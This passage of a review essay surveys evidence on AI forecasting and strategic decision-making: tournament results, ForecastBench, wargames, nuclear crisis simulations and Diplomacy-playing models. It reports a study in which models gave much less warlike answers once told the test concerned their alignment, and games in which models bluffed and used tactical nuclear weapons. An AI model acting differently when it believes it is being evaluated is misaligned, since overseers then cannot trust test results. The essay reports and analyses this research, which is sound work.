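| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The summer figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which found a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals outscored every bot, so the best still have an edge as individuals.

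These tournaments also test voting directly. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, far below the team of ten. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.5 and teams of two to ten bots scored about −2, while teams of 30 or more did clearly worse. The differences among the small teams could be chance. But weaker forecasters evidently shared enough errors to lower the large teams' scores, so a system that averages the views of everyone who ever wrote about strategy might do worse than one that selects a few good judges.

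A second comparison, ForecastBench, mixes questions drawn from prediction markets with questions about data such as stock prices. It gives 50 points for answering 50% every time and 100 for perfect foresight. In October 2026, Harford listed superforecasters at 68.9, the best specialized AI systems at 68.8, ordinary people at 62.8 and language models without special tuning at just over 61. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the project, had published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

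The human baseline in this comparison is weaker than it looks. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the result, but the comparison's organizers acknowledge that their statistical adjustment for different questions becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment also objects that few of the questions concern new geopolitical situations. Its examples of other questions include whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo.

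The systems may owe much of their success on the market questions to copying the current market price, which is supplied with each question. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined 527 forecasters, including the superforecasters. Of those with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than the price they had received, and none reliably beat it. Because a market price already combines the opinions of many traders, a system that repeats it can outperform most people without adding any judgement of its own.

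Imitation alone didn't produce the best results in either competition. Cassi's system breaks a question into parts, searches for recent news, combines forecasts from several models, and has another model review their reasoning. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trains forecasters with reinforcement learning because correct, detailed examples of human forecasting are hard to obtain. The untuned language models, which are closer to pure imitators, score slightly below the general public.

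Choosing a strategy also requires predicting what would follow from each option. Kennedy needed to know how Khrushchev would respond to a blockade and how he would respond to an air strike on the missiles. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions about a year earlier, and that experts still rate them below top superforecasters. Conditional questions can also mislead because the condition may share a cause with the outcome, as attacks and victories did in the table of battles. The ForecastBench researchers study this problem using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position and change a single decision.

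A more direct test would ask a model to judge past decisions. *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (2026) did this with 127 major strategic decisions from 1945 to 2020. Its model's 12-month predictions were 73.2% accurate, compared with 68.4% for human experts and 64.1% for GPT-4. But the model may have remembered some of the outcomes, because language models learn from many texts about those decisions and their consequences. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites evidence that telling models to pretend they don't know an outcome doesn't reliably remove their hindsight.

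### Wargames and simulated crises

Wargames require decisions instead of forecasts, but most of these experiments don't measure skill. They also use finished chat models, so none of them isolates the effect of imitation.

The newest results on how models behave conflict. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, September 2026) describes a game in which AI players led two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. League and Dawson expected escalation because of earlier studies, but the two sides at first avoided war. The game had no human teams for comparison, so it couldn't show whether people would have done better.

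Small changes in wording can alter a model's strategy. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios varied the chance of success, public support, economic cost, and civilian and military deaths. The average answer was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when Chupilkin added one sentence telling the models that the test concerned their alignment with human values. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models before this change, and civilian deaths had the largest influence on 12 after it. The experiment had no human participants and no correct answers, but it suggests that the question of what "the model" would have done in 1914 has no single answer. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) mentions similar findings, including a study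 in which running the same crisis again changed the models' decisions.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six models with groups of students in four simulated crises, including disputes over Taiwan and Greenland. In each round, the models and students chose from the same lists of economic, security and political actions. The models matched the students' choices 25–54% of the time in the first round, but only 16–33% in the second, after the crises had developed. The models also agreed with one another slightly more than with the students, which suggests that a panel of them would provide few independent judgments. Agreement with the students is not a measure of skill, because the students' choices were not necessarily good and a model that disagreed with them may have been right.

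Payne measured success, but only against other models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention, which could be a bluff, and secretly chose an action from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Small random accidents sometimes made an action more aggressive than the model had chosen.

| Model | Games won, no deadline | Games won, with deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
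|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

(The last column includes games that each model played against itself.)

The reversal in games with a deadline shows how poorly success in one kind of crisis predicts success in another. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in open-ended games that its opponents learned to ignore its threats. When it faced defeat at a deadline, it escalated suddenly and caught them unprepared.

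The models had absorbed ideas from strategic writing, such as building a reputation in order to exploit it later, but they didn't reproduce the historical pattern of restraint. Nuclear powers have fought and threatened one another without using nuclear weapons, and leaders in real crises have made concessions, as Kennedy did over the US missiles in Turkey. In Payne's games, no model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. This may be because the literature on nuclear strategy contains many more imagined nuclear wars than real ones. The rules of the game may also have rewarded aggression more than real crises do.

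These results fit an earlier study that *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarizes. Five models each ran simulated states through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and none reduced tensions over a simulation. That study also did not measure whether escalation served the states' interests.

In the largest comparison with experts, *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) presented a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan to 214 people with national-security experience, divided into 48 teams. Three OpenAI models received the same briefing and simulated teams of players, with 80 games for each version of the setup. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The more advanced models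 therefore played less like the experts, but the game can't show whether they played better or worse, because by design it has no best action.

The researchers also varied the backgrounds and personalities of the simulated players, even making all of them pacifists or aggressive sociopaths, but the models' choices hardly changed. Members of simulated teams also agreed with one another far too readily, unlike Kennedy's advisers. These were early models, but the results suggest that asking such a model for an excellent general's decision is unlikely to produce a different answer from asking for a good general's.

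A design from December 2023 comes closer to testing skill. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a human team and an AI team separately faced the same human-played China, which responded to each team's decisions independently. Giving both teams the same opponent makes their outcomes easier to compare. One crisis isn't enough to separate skill from luck, though, and the teams soon face different crises because the opponent responds differently to each. Researchers would need to run the exercise many times and score it by a rule agreed on in advance.

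### Language models at the Diplomacy board

The board game Diplomacy has such a scoring rule and keeps some features of real statecraft, including alliances and broken promises. Language models can talk to the other players as well as give orders, unlike the earlier agents that played without negotiation.

*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) reports the clearest experiment on imitation. It analysed 4,000 games between humans and found that certain tactics, such as building rapport and reassuring an ally, predicted success. Language models at first used a different mix of tactics, but fine-tuning on human messages made them more human-like. Copying the successful tactics might also improve a model's results, but the researchers didn't have the fine-tuned models play. Success may also make it easier for players to be reassuring, so the tactics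 may not be what helps them win.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tested how well ordinary language models play Diplomacy without special training for the game. After the researchers improved the written description of the board, even a model with 24 billion parameters could reliably finish a game, and larger models generally played better. General training on text and its later stages can therefore produce a competent player, but because the study mainly compared models with each other, it doesn't show that such a player surpasses the people who wrote about the game.

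The strongest result required a training target other than human moves. Meta's Cicero, a 2022 agent for the full game of Diplomacy, including negotiation, had combined a language model with strategic planning. Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, fine-tuned a language model that outperformed Cicero with 1.5% as much data. They trained it towards a game-theoretic equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, so it didn't have to treat the most common human move as the best one. They also broke each turn into a separate decision for each unit. The model's knowledge from text probably helped it learn from so few examples.
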